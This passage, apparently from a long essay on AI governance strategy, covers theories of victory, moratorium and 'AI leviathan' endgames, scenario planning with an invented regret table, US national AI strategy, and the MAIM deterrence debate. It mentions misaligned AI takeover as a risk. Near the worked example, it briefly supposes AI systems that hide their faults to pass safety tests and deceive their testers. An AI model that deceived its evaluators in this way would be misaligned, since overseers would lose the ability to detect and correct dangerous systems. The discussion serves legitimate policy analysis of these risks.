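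Ord guesses that security needs only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He doesn't think the answer is a world state, which he fears could become totalitarian or fix bad values permanently. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess answers the question of who will steer with "no one in particular – or, more accurately, all of us at once", and he thinks much better global governance could emerge gradually over the next century and a half. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons gives this view some support, since most countries have done without the bomb although nobody decided for humanity. But the treaty relied on two superpowers to pressure the rest. Gradual change may also take too long. If Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century is right and stays constant, the risk over 150 years is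 about 24 percent.

Hanson mainly criticises the long reflection. He argues that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices in the same direction, which can alter a society so deeply within a few decades that nobody could afford to undo the result. Preventing such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and would amount to world government. People would also get used to a static world, and if ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and to make moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

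Ord could reply that he wants to hold back only bold steps that might lock in the future, while ordinary life goes on. Hanson argues that ordinary life locks in the future too, and for a pause of thousands of years he seems to be right. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. That is much less than MacAskill had in mind, but it might be enough to delay settling other planets until there were rules for it. Hanson's argument largely doesn't apply to the first phase, because governments can reduce particular risks without stopping social change.

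### When states put themselves first

Governments exist to protect their own countries, and great powers have often accepted risks to everyone to gain an advantage over a rival. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century.

A nation can't outlive humanity, so the goals of national and human survival overlap. But a country may still not pay for safety when most of the benefit goes to others. Imagine twenty equal countries, each of which can spend 10 on a safety measure that prevents expected losses of 100, spread evenly among them. A country that acts alone pays 10 and gains 5, so it does nothing. If all twenty act, each pays 10 and gains 100. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that in this kind of case, everyone would pay for security if the others did, but nobody will pay alone. He proposes finding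 mechanisms that let countries commit together.

Rivals have sometimes found ways to verify each other's arms reductions. Ord told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets, they sawed aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see. This solved the problem of trust, because each side could check what the other had done. Verification helps less when a state wants to stay ahead. In the example of the twenty countries, everyone gains equally, but a government that cares mainly about its lead over a rival gets little from an equal gain. Verification is therefore most useful when both sides already prefer a limit to a race.

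### Predicting the very long run

Bostrom himself provides some of the best evidence against macrostrategy. He describes "deliberation ladders", in which each new consideration reverses the advice that came before it. One concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules:

1. Society should fund it, because it could improve medicine and energy.
2. It should not, because terrorists or armies could use it to make terrible weapons.
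3. It should, because otherwise less responsible people will develop it first.
4. It should not, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
5. It should, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project exists, and a project that starts early will run for longer.
6. It should not, because superintelligence might remove the danger from nanotechnology, so it would be better for superintelligence to come first.

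Bostrom sees no reason to think the ladder ends there. He isn't even sure whether faster economic growth is good in the long run. He suggests that a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for a computer science department may make the world slightly worse by speeding up AI.

Wrong predictions can do great harm when governments believe them. 80,000 Hours cites Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, whose warning of imminent global famine turned out to be wildly exaggerated. Many Indian states came to require sterilisation for access to water, ration cards or medical care, and China later adopted its one-child policy.

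Defenders of macrostrategy usually argue that preventing extinction doesn't require forecasting the distant future, because extinction would happen in the near term and be permanent. Bostrom therefore proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. He compares it to the way chess programs judge a position by simple features, such as which pieces remain, because they can't calculate to the end of the game. He also advises against hasty and irrevocable action, and suggests changing one's plans less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another argument may soon support the opposite change.

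This defence works for aims such as preventing a nuclear war or detecting a new pathogen early, which most people would favour anyway. It gives little support to long chains of reasoning like the sixth step of the ladder. India and China show that even an alarming forecast is a poor basis for coercive measures that do irreversible harm. Ord told Fitch that people who take seriously the idea that they must never fail, even once, may build institutions that go too far.

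### Advanced AI before any reflection

Ord's sequence of phases assumes that people can become safe first and decide what they want afterwards. Several readers in *AMA* doubted this. One asked whether reaching security might require choices that are hard to reverse, such as worldwide policing that becomes permanent totalitarianism, or a decision about which values to build into AI. Another argued that once a superintelligence does what people intend, it could speed up their thinking so much that reflection would not take long.

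MacAskill had partly answered the second reader in 2018. He thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted the systems to supply arguments and people to make the judgements, perhaps handing decisions to the systems gradually over a very long period. Under this arrangement, fast AI systems would shorten the research, but ten billion people would still need time to understand the arguments and settle their disagreements.

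The first reader's worry is harder to answer. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that people rely too much on wise descendants to correct present mistakes. In his view, if careful and compassionate thinkers end up in control, most of the bad futures will already have been avoided. He worries about the futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control. In a related case against maxipok, *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that the long-term future also depends on which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in, and that people can influence these without reducing existential risk.

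MacAskill has since revised the goal. His essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* (2026) proposes "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society could reach a future close to the best possible, even though nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled how people would make decisions and left room to experiment. Viatopia doesn't need a pause of 10,000 years, so it avoids much of Hanson's objection. But people would still have to settle some questions early, including who holds power and which decisions can wait. If a few companies or governments gain control of the most capable AI systems first, they may settle those questions for everyone else.

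## Theories of victory and how to choose among them

A theory of victory describes what success would be and gives a causal account of how to reach it. Ord's plan mostly leaves out the causal account. Military writers developed the idea of a theory of victory, and Convergence Analysis has applied it to AI. Several theories of victory for AI compete, and people have to choose among them before they know how hard alignment is or how soon the most dangerous systems will arrive.

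### What military writers mean by victory

Some military writers use "theory of victory" to mean an account of what victory is, and others use it to mean an account of how to win a particular war. In *Theory of Victory*, Bartholomees (2008), a historian at the US Army War College, argues that victory is an opinion about the political situation after a war, so reasonable people can disagree about who won. Iraq's army lost heavily in 1991, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power and claimed to have won. After the 1973 war, Anwar Sadat persuaded Egyptians that they had won, even though Israeli troops had cut off one of Egypt's two attacking armies. That belief allowed him to make peace with Israel.

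Bartholomees measures success in war on two scales. Achievement is how far a side met its goals, and decisiveness is how far the result settled the dispute behind the war. The Allies achieved a great deal in 1918, but their win made some of the underlying disputes worse. He reserves the word "victory" for a lasting success that settles the dispute and that the loser acknowledges. In the case of AI, a government that makes one company withdraw a dangerous model has achieved something but settled little if three other companies are about to release similar ones.

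Brad Roberts's *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020) is about how to win. Roberts, who directed a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, starts from a dictionary definition, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy". He adds that the principles must explain how ends, ways and means connect. In his view, Russia and China both have such a theory for a war near their borders. They would seize territory quickly, then threaten such heavy losses that America's allies split and Washington decides the territory isn't worth fighting for. Victory would include showing other allies that American promises are unreliable. An opponent who understands this theory can look for its weakest assumption, which might be that the allies will split.

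A strategy can line up ends, ways and means and still lack such an explanation. Roberts calls such a strategy "a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope". Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, complains that policymakers too often leave their assumptions about cause and effect unstated. Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan* offers a formula for stating them: action X will produce response Y because of reason Z. This is fuller than Biddle's formula because it includes the reason. Suppose the United States sails an aircraft carrier through the Taiwan Strait after Chinese military flights near the island. It hopes Beijing will expect it to defend Taiwan, because the voyage demonstrates resolve. Once a planner has written this down, critics can ask whether Beijing might see the voyage as a provocation instead.

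### Whether victory needs an enemy and past wars

Randall's claim that there is no strategy without an enemy seems to apply even more strongly to victory, since winning usually requires someone to lose. A misaligned AI system might be an enemy, but a company that skimps on testing or a government that fears falling behind is not.

Some of Roberts's critics prefer the phrase "theory of success", and he agrees that it suits grand strategy. Hoffman prefers it for national strategies because they rarely aim to defeat anyone. Roberts keeps "victory" for a war with Russia or China because he thinks leaders in both countries see the contest as zero-sum. But he also quotes Thomas Schelling, who held that winning means "gaining according to one's own value system", whether or not the other side loses. By that standard, two rival states can both win by avoiding a war or a loss of control over AI. The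 concept therefore works without an enemy, but "theory of success" would be a better name for it in AI policy because people who talk about victory may start to treat a rival's setback as progress.

Military theorists can also learn from past wars, while people planning for superintelligence have no comparable record. In *Theories of Victory*, a lecture in the archives of the US Naval War College, Lee (2005) could draw on Pericles's plan to use Athenian sea power to frustrate the Spartans, who wanted a battle on land.

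This is a good reason to have low confidence in any complete theory of victory for AI. But Roberts is in a similar position, because two nuclear powers have never fought the kind of war he writes about. He recommends testing a theory with wargames, exercises and critics who argue the enemy's side. Someone with a theory about AI can also break it into separate claims and look for evidence on each. A ban on dangerous systems, for example, would work only if inspectors could detect a large training run, states kept to the agreement, and experts could tell which systems were dangerous. Engineers can test detection now, and the history of arms control is some guide to whether states would comply. Experts will largely be guessing where the threshold for danger lies until systems come close to it.

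### Convergence's tests and its three candidates

Convergence Analysis divides a theory of victory into an endgame, the state of affairs to reach, and a strategy for reaching it. It compares this approach to chess, where beginners often do better to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every trap. Similarly, working towards one safe state may be easier than blocking each danger separately. The comparison makes AI policy look somewhat more reliable than it is, because chess openings, unlike AI policies, have been tested in a huge number of games.

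Convergence judges a theory of victory on five points:

- **Security.** The endgame should make existential risk from AI negligible for a very long time.
- **Options.** It should not commit humanity permanently to a bad or mediocre future.
- **Plausibility.** The strategy should have a realistic chance. Persuading every AI company to stop work immediately and voluntarily does not.
- **Guidance.** The strategy should tell people what to do. Hoping that engineers run into some unforeseen technical barrier does not.
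- **Robustness.** The theory should work across all plausible scenarios, if necessary by prescribing different actions in different ones.

Convergence suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years as an example of enough security. The lower end of that range is too lax. At a constant yearly risk, an expected 500 years before failure means about an 18 percent chance of failure per century, slightly more than Ord's estimate of the present risk from all causes. Convergence Analysis, in its work on scenario planning, asks instead for a yearly risk that keeps falling. It accepts that a less secure arrangement may be worth having for a while if it gives people time to build a better one.

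Its first candidate is a moratorium, in which governments agree to stop AI development beyond a set threshold for as long as necessary. Convergence Analysis quotes two advocates. Anthony Aguirre argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below the threshold, and can build more powerful ones later if they judge that safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky would allow no exceptions for militaries and would keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improve. He would also have states destroy an illegal data centre by air strike if they had to.

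A moratorium that held would be very secure, and people could always lift it, but it would be hard to achieve. Every state would have to believe that no rival was building in secret, and all of them would be giving up large benefits. Arms control and climate policy offer only limited reason to expect convergence. Hiroshima turned opinion against the bomb without endangering all of humanity, and the climate has changed slowly enough for scientists to reach agreement and engineers to develop other sources of energy. With dangerous AI, there may be no survivable demonstration of the danger and less time to respond.

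An "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. It would solve the problem of enforcement. The first developer to build very powerful AI might impose it, much as Russell wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly, or rival states might create it together so that none had to trust the others.

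A leviathan does worst on keeping options open, because people might be unable to correct a mistake in its design. The writer Samuel Hammond proposes a "bounded" leviathan that humans could still control, but whoever controlled it could abuse it. The plan also gives little guidance on who should build it or whose interests it should serve. Bartholomees's question of who decides what counts as victory is especially important here, because the builders might consider the outcome a victory when no one else did.

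Under Convergence's rule, a leviathan is not worth trying if the first very powerful system is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan. The rule is flawed because it compares one option's chance of failure with the other's chance of success. Suppose a leviathan had a 30 percent chance of turning out harmful and a moratorium had a 20 percent chance of success. The rule would reject the leviathan, even though it had a 70 percent chance of going well. It would be better to compare the two chances of success and then consider what happens if each option fails. A failed moratorium may leave time to try something else, whereas a harmful leviathan probably would not.

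The last candidate is defensive acceleration, a term coined by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Governments and companies would speed up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and alignment research, and hold back those that mainly help attackers, with the aim of keeping defence permanently ahead. A risky technology could go ahead once the defences against it were ready, so nothing would be off limits for ever. Governments would also have clear tasks, such as funding defensive research and banning some offensive technologies.

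But companies develop what they can sell, and it is often hard to tell defence from attack. A system that finds software flaws, for example, helps whoever uses it first. If defensive acceleration requires rival states to hold back offensive technologies, it faces the same difficulty as a moratorium. It also depends on alignment, because deploying many defensive systems would add to the danger if they pursued goals of their own. Convergence suggests that it may work better alongside another theory than by itself.

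### Strategic clarity and the nine visions

Convergence does not choose among the three, but asks people who work on AI policy to say which theory they hold, because those with incompatible theories may undo each other's work. Maas (2022) shares this concern in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, and separates three things that people in the field might want. They have strategic clarity if they can explain in detail how their actions would lead to success, consensus if nearly all of them accept the same explanation, and coherence if those with different explanations at least avoid wrecking one another's efforts.

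Maas divides clarity into three parts: a detailed understanding of the problem, knowledge of who could act and with what tools, and a theory of victory for ranking the options. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, sorts the field's research in much the same way. Theories of victory are the least developed part. Convergence Analysis finds much less published work on how people could avert a catastrophe than on how AI could cause one.

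Maas lists fifteen perspectives, the last left blank for one he has not thought of. Supporters of the "partisan" view would pick one developer and help it win the race safely. Supporters of the "coalitional" view want a joint programme that makes a race unnecessary, and supporters of "containing" want to coordinate so that the most powerful systems come late or never. One reader replied that people should do more or less all of these. Maas agreed that a mixture makes sense while so much is uncertain, but pointed out that some of the actions conflict. An organisation that has openly backed one country's developers will find it hard to broker a joint programme.

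He tentatively prefers a mixture that changes with the evidence. By default he favours research, better alignment tools and institutions that can adapt. If very powerful AI seemed close and alignment had a reasonable chance of succeeding, he would switch to rules written specifically for such systems and to intensive technical preparation for the first one. If alignment looked almost hopeless, he would switch to containment.

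*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine strategic visions, or high-level views of how the world could pass safely to having very powerful AI. The visions differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers deal with one another. The report assesses each vision's feasibility and its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned systems, war brought on by competition over AI, and concentration of power. Misuse by criminals or terrorists is not one of the three, so a vision could do well in this comparison and still offer little protection against someone who used AI to make a pathogen.

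The report sums up its assessments in a table coloured red, yellow and green, and calls these ratings subjective. Nobody has carried out any of the nine visions, so the ratings are its four authors' informed expectations, not measurements.

The list of cruxes is probably more useful than the ratings. A crux is an open question whose answer would change which strategy one prefers. Delaney and colleagues' examples include how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between states. Two people who disagree about a policy can use the list to find out whether they have different goals or only different expectations. If only their expectations differ, new evidence could lead them to agree.

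Some policies are attractive whatever the answers. The IAPS report finds that almost every vision calls for better cybersecurity at AI companies. A stolen model could wipe out one country's lead, break a moratorium or give criminals dangerous abilities. Increasing America's lead over China is more divisive, and looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power between states.

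### Planning for several futures

Forecasts about AI have a poor record, so strategists can't rely on them to resolve cruxes. Convergence Analysis cites a survey in which AI researchers disagreed widely and gave different answers when the wording of a question changed. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters barely beat chance. In another tournament, specialists and people with excellent forecasting records debated the risk of extinction from AI for months, but the two groups' estimates did not converge.

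Scenario planning helps planners prepare without relying on a single forecast. They choose a few uncertain features of the world, combine their possible values into scenarios, and ask how each strategy would do in each one. For example, three levels of alignment difficulty and three speeds of AI progress make nine scenarios. The features need to be considered together because they interact. Fast progress is alarming if alignment is hard, but it may be welcome if alignment is easy.

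The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield that had 486 possible combinations of features, so they examined most of the features one at a time and could not see how those features interact. Kilian and colleagues had 14 features and more than 15 million combinations. They used expert forecasts to pick out four representative scenarios, which brings back the dependence on forecasts that scenario planning was meant to reduce. Planners also still need probabilities, because if one strategy works in half of the scenarios and another works in the other half, they have to judge which half is more likely.

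A well-known recent example comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the same administration. They wrote it for *Foreign Affairs*, and Kritik Bakış also published the text as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or plateau for an extended period with uneven abilities? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced systems, or concentrating on using and imitating what others build? With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

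In world one, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. The United States might then need something like a second Manhattan Project, with the tightest export controls it can enforce, while also seeking an agreement with China on mutual restraint. In world two, China is not racing, so the United States has time to slow down for safety, and its main task is to use its lead in a way that other countries will trust. In world three, China is racing and copying is easy. A lead is then short-lived, so resilience against attacks matters more, and the two governments have a stronger shared interest in keeping the technology from terrorists. World four is the same except that China is not racing, which gives the United States a brief lead that it could use to strengthen its defences. Worlds five to eight repeat these combinations without superintelligence. World five, for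 instance, is a long contest over innovation with lower stakes.

Sullivan and Feldman think computing power, manufacturing, basic research, risk management and cooperation with allies are among the priorities that apply in most of these worlds. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they advise officials to choose the scenario that seems most likely and then test their policies against more dangerous scenarios.

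The essay is clearer than most policy essays about what would change its advice, but its worlds are less stable than the grid suggests. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing as soon as the United States reaches superintelligence, so world two could turn into world one almost immediately. They also define success as an American advantage that serves security, prosperity and democratic values, so a Chinese or Indian reader would rate the same worlds differently. They discuss loss of control as a risk to manage in several worlds, but none of their three questions is about how hard alignment is. If it is hard enough, reaching superintelligence first could be a disaster for the country that does it.

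Some planners look for robust strategies, which do acceptably well across many possible futures even if they are best in none. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of proposals for European governments, tests policies against five futures: AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate after a serious incident, or AI systems take over AI research. CFG's assessors kept twenty of more than forty options because they did well in all five. The most urgent include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and funding basic research on AI safety.

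This is a sensible way to choose what to do first, but it tends to exclude measures that matter enormously in one future and hardly at all in the others. CFG says it preferred robust and achievable options to those that suit one scenario or are politically difficult. Preparing to halt AI development in an emergency suits one scenario and is politically difficult, but it might be the most important measure in the worst future.

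### How alignment difficulty and time change the choice

Most proposals for governing very powerful AI assume one of three strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who build aligned systems and spread them widely as a defence against dangerous ones. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, develops AI as fast as it can, and uses its lead to keep everyone else safe. A global moratorium stops development above some level of capability to allow time for alignment research and better institutions.

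Cooperative development is most attractive when alignment is easy and very powerful AI is a long way off, because ordinary regulation can then keep up. If very powerful AI is twenty years or more away, cooperative development may be the best choice even if alignment is hard, since researchers could make a breakthrough in the meantime. Strategic advantage becomes more attractive when alignment is easy or moderately hard and very powerful AI is less than about five years away, because rules may come too late and one dominant, careful actor could protect others from misuse. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody can control what they have built. A moratorium is then the best option unless very powerful AI is a long way off.

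A moratorium may also be best when time is extremely short, even if alignment is fairly easy, because societies would have no chance to prepare for misuse or sudden disruption. But this ranking assumes that all three strategies are feasible, and a moratorium is the hardest to bring about. The less time there is, the less likely rival governments are to negotiate one from scratch, so its supporters need to prepare the agreement long before governments are willing to sign it.

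Some strategies are also easier to abandon than others. A government that starts with cooperative development can tighten the rules until they amount to a moratorium, or switch to seeking an advantage. Switching away from strategic advantage is much harder, because by then the government has made its rivals suspicious and sped up the race. A moratorium can give way to cooperative development, but the change is dangerous if chips keep improving while research on advanced models stops, because developers may make a sudden leap when the ban ends.

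### A worked example

Suppose officials must choose a strategy without knowing whether alignment is easy, moderately hard or very hard. The scores below are invented ratings, from 0 to 100, of how well each strategy would turn out at each level of difficulty. The average treats the three levels as equally likely.

| Strategy | Easy | Moderate | Very hard | Average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
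| Cooperation | 90 | 55 | 10 | 51.7 | 50 |
| Advantage | 70 | 60 | 5 | 45.0 | 55 |
| Moratorium | 45 | 45 | 60 | 50.0 | 45 |

Regret is the gap between a strategy's score and the best score available at a given level of alignment difficulty. If alignment turns out to be very hard, officials who chose cooperation score 10 when they could have scored 60, so their regret is 50. A cautious official might choose the strategy whose worst regret is smallest.

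Officials who judge strategies by their average outcome should choose cooperation, which has the best average. Those who want to limit their worst mistake should choose the moratorium, because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other strategy. That regret comes when alignment is easy, because the world then gives up most of the benefits of AI for nothing.

The averages are also close enough that a small change in the odds can reverse their order. Suppose the chance that alignment is very hard is *p*, and the other two levels are equally likely. Cooperation then averages 72.5(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, and the moratorium averages 45(1 − *p*) + 60*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 35 percent, so an official who raises their estimate of *p* from 30 to 40 percent should switch from cooperation to the moratorium. Experts forecast AI too poorly for anyone to claim to know which estimate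 is right.

Officials might do better with a fourth strategy, to cooperate but stop if warned. They would follow cooperative development while preparing to halt it, for example by agreeing on inspections and on which test results would trigger a stop. These preparations lower the scores slightly, to 88 if alignment is easy and 53 if it is moderately hard. If alignment is very hard, the score is 10 + 45*q*, where *q* is the chance that a warning comes in time and people heed it. A successful stop scores 55, slightly less than the 60 for a moratorium in place from the start.

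| Chance of a timely warning that people heed (*q*) | Score if very hard | Average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50.3 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 28 | 56.3 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 46 | 62.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 55 | 65.3 | 7 |

At *q* = 0.8, this strategy has the highest average and the smallest worst regret, although some other strategy beats it at each level of difficulty. It is robust in the sense CFG's planners wanted. Even at a much lower *q*, it has a better average than cooperation (above about 9 percent) and a smaller worst regret than the moratorium (above about 11 percent).

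When *q* is zero, the fourth strategy is slightly worse on average than plain cooperation, because its preparations achieve nothing. Raising *q* from 0 to 0.8 raises its average by 12 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the original three strategies. With these numbers, reliable warning signs are worth more than choosing correctly among cooperation, advantage and a moratorium.

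A better test raises *q* only if people act on the result. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that tests reveal the danger in time, but only a 50 percent chance that governments and companies then stop. Then *q* is 0.4. Making sure that they stop would double it to 0.8, while a perfect test alone would raise it only to 0.5.

False alarms also lower the average score. Suppose a mistaken stop reduces the score to 45, the same as for an unnecessary moratorium. If false alarms have a 10 percent chance of stopping development when alignment is easy or moderately hard, the average falls by 1.7 points, while a rise of 10 percentage points in *q* adds only 1.5. Making a test more sensitive therefore lowers the average if it raises the chance of a false alarm as much as the chance of a real warning.

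*q* is likely to be lowest when alignment is very hard, which is the only case where it matters. Systems that hide their faults would pass the tests meant to expose them, and a company close to a breakthrough would have strong reasons to explain away an ambiguous result. Officials can make such a result harder to explain away by deciding in advance which results require a stop and who can order one. They also need tests that work even on a system that is trying to deceive its testers.

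## National strategies for the AI race

Most theories of victory for AI describe what would make the whole world safe. US officials have the narrower job of protecting one country while China also builds powerful AI. Several writers have therefore applied grand strategy in its usual sense, as something a state has, to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. These writers disagree less about goals than about how much the winner of the race would gain.

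### What Washington has adopted

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan promotes American AI abroad, from chips to applications, so that allies will build on it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts this with the Biden administration's policy, which relied heavily on export controls on advanced chips and proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power. Allies and partners objected, and President Trump withdrew the rules.

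The plan's end is American leadership in AI, and its means include faster construction, lighter regulation and exports. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, an endorsement of the plan by the consultancy American Global Strategies, quotes its main causal claim: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. This holds only if foreign customers find it hard to switch. A government that worries about depending on Washington may pay extra for a Chinese or home-grown system, and the size of the American ecosystem would then bring less influence than the plan's drafters expect.

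The National Security Strategy of November 2025 states that AI "will decide the future of military power", but this claim doesn't explain how to stay safe from AI. The line is quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as National Power*, reads the document as making AI part of national power, whereas earlier policy had treated it as an industry or an ethical problem.

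These documents probably do not add up to a grand strategy. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate among Harvard students on whether the national AI strategy was sufficient, for which the organisers defined that strategy by four separate administration documents. Mahmood (2026), writing from a think tank friendly to the administration, makes the same complaint in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.

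RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025) had already reached a similar view in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They surveyed existing AI strategy documents and concluded that the Action Plan lists short- and medium-term steps but is not a comprehensive national strategy. To help officials think about one, they described six archetypal strategies. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era* (Pascal's Chatbot Q&As), a ChatGPT-written summary of their work, names the six and gives a goal and some risks for each.

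| Archetypal strategy | What it puts first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve responsible U.S. AI technology leadership | The best models and chips, with aligned systems | Freely available models spread and erode the lead |
| Accelerate domestic diffusion and application | Use of AI in every part of the economy | Disrupted workers and cautious officials slow adoption |
| Establish U.S. global network predominance | Being the hub for chips, cloud services and data centres | Other countries resent the dependence or buy subsidised Chinese systems |
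| Ensure domestic safety and alignment | Fewer catastrophic risks, through licensing and emergency capacity | Innovation slows while other countries ignore American rules |
| Maximize shared benefits for the American people | Better jobs, health care and education | Inequality and distrust grow anyway |
| Maximize shared benefits for the world community | Help with global problems such as disease and climate | Budgets run short and China wins more partners |

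According to the summary, no archetype is sufficient alone, and combining them involves trade-offs. A licensing system that makes models safer may delay the next model, and money spent on data centres abroad can't be spent on retraining workers at home. The Action Plan mostly pursues technological leadership and a dominant global network. Only the fourth archetype focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, and licensing American models does not reduce the risk from a dangerous project in another country.

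### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

The best-known proposal for dealing with foreign projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to prevent any state from gaining sole control of superintelligence, and to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help make weapons.

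*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries combine deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence means threatening to disrupt a rival's project if it becomes a bid for dominance. Nonproliferation means restricting access to advanced chips and dangerous capabilities, much as governments restrict nuclear material. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. The paper rejects a hands-off policy because that would let dangerous capabilities spread, a moratorium because nobody could enforce it, and an attempt at monopoly because that would provoke rivals.

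They call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument for it in a reply to critics. It runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully.
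3. The likeliest way to gain such a lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. This is also a likely way to lose control of the result, which would threaten even the developer's allies.
4. Rivals can disrupt such a project, because it needs enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and most developers have weak security.
5. So rivals will threaten to disrupt it, and a state that expects this will avoid the most provocative methods.

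The proposal works only if states can recognise a dangerous project in time and make a credible threat to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would make such threats anyway. They want governments to make the threats more orderly by agreeing on which activities are unacceptable, responding in graduated steps, and eventually inspecting each other's data centres.

### Whether the threat would work

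*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, is the main critique of MAIM. Mazarr later restated and extended it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because each side plans to strike first. During the Cold War, neither side gained by striking first because the other could retaliate.

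Hendrycks and Khoja accept that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs in structure from nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran is far weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons. An attack on an AI project in China, which does have them, could lead to a much larger war.

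Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it destroyed. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and having no project is worth 0. If rivals have a 90 percent chance of stopping the project, going ahead is still worth 10 on average. To make going ahead worse than giving up, rivals would have to impose a further loss of more than 11 when they stop the project. Wasted money might supply part of that loss and fear of a wider conflict the rest, but then the wider conflict would be the deterrent, not the loss of the project.

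Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a rival and learning its aims is a much more modest goal than preventing a monopoly. A strategy with this goal also needs its own criterion for failure, since otherwise either restraint or defiance by the rival could count as success.

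Reliably observing a rival's progress is a harder problem, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates the difficulty. Suppose that one in twenty of a rival's large projects is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence analysts recognise nine in ten of those but also raise a false alarm about one in ten of the others. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no such threat, and the other side would have good reason to retaliate.

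Some critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, tests the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated trigger and a credible response, and concludes that the current version fails. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a trigger. They add that a vague line can still work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. That is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to try. Recursion would also be harder to detect than a blackout, because it happens inside a data centre.

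Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the charge that MAIM would create a hair-trigger standoff. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without deterrence. Announcing the threats could reduce that danger if it leads to talks and inspections, but it could also give each government's planners a standing reason to prepare attacks and to treat every ambiguous report as urgent. The case for inspections is therefore stronger than the case for the threats, although Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would agree to inspections without the pressure of threats.

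### Riding out the race

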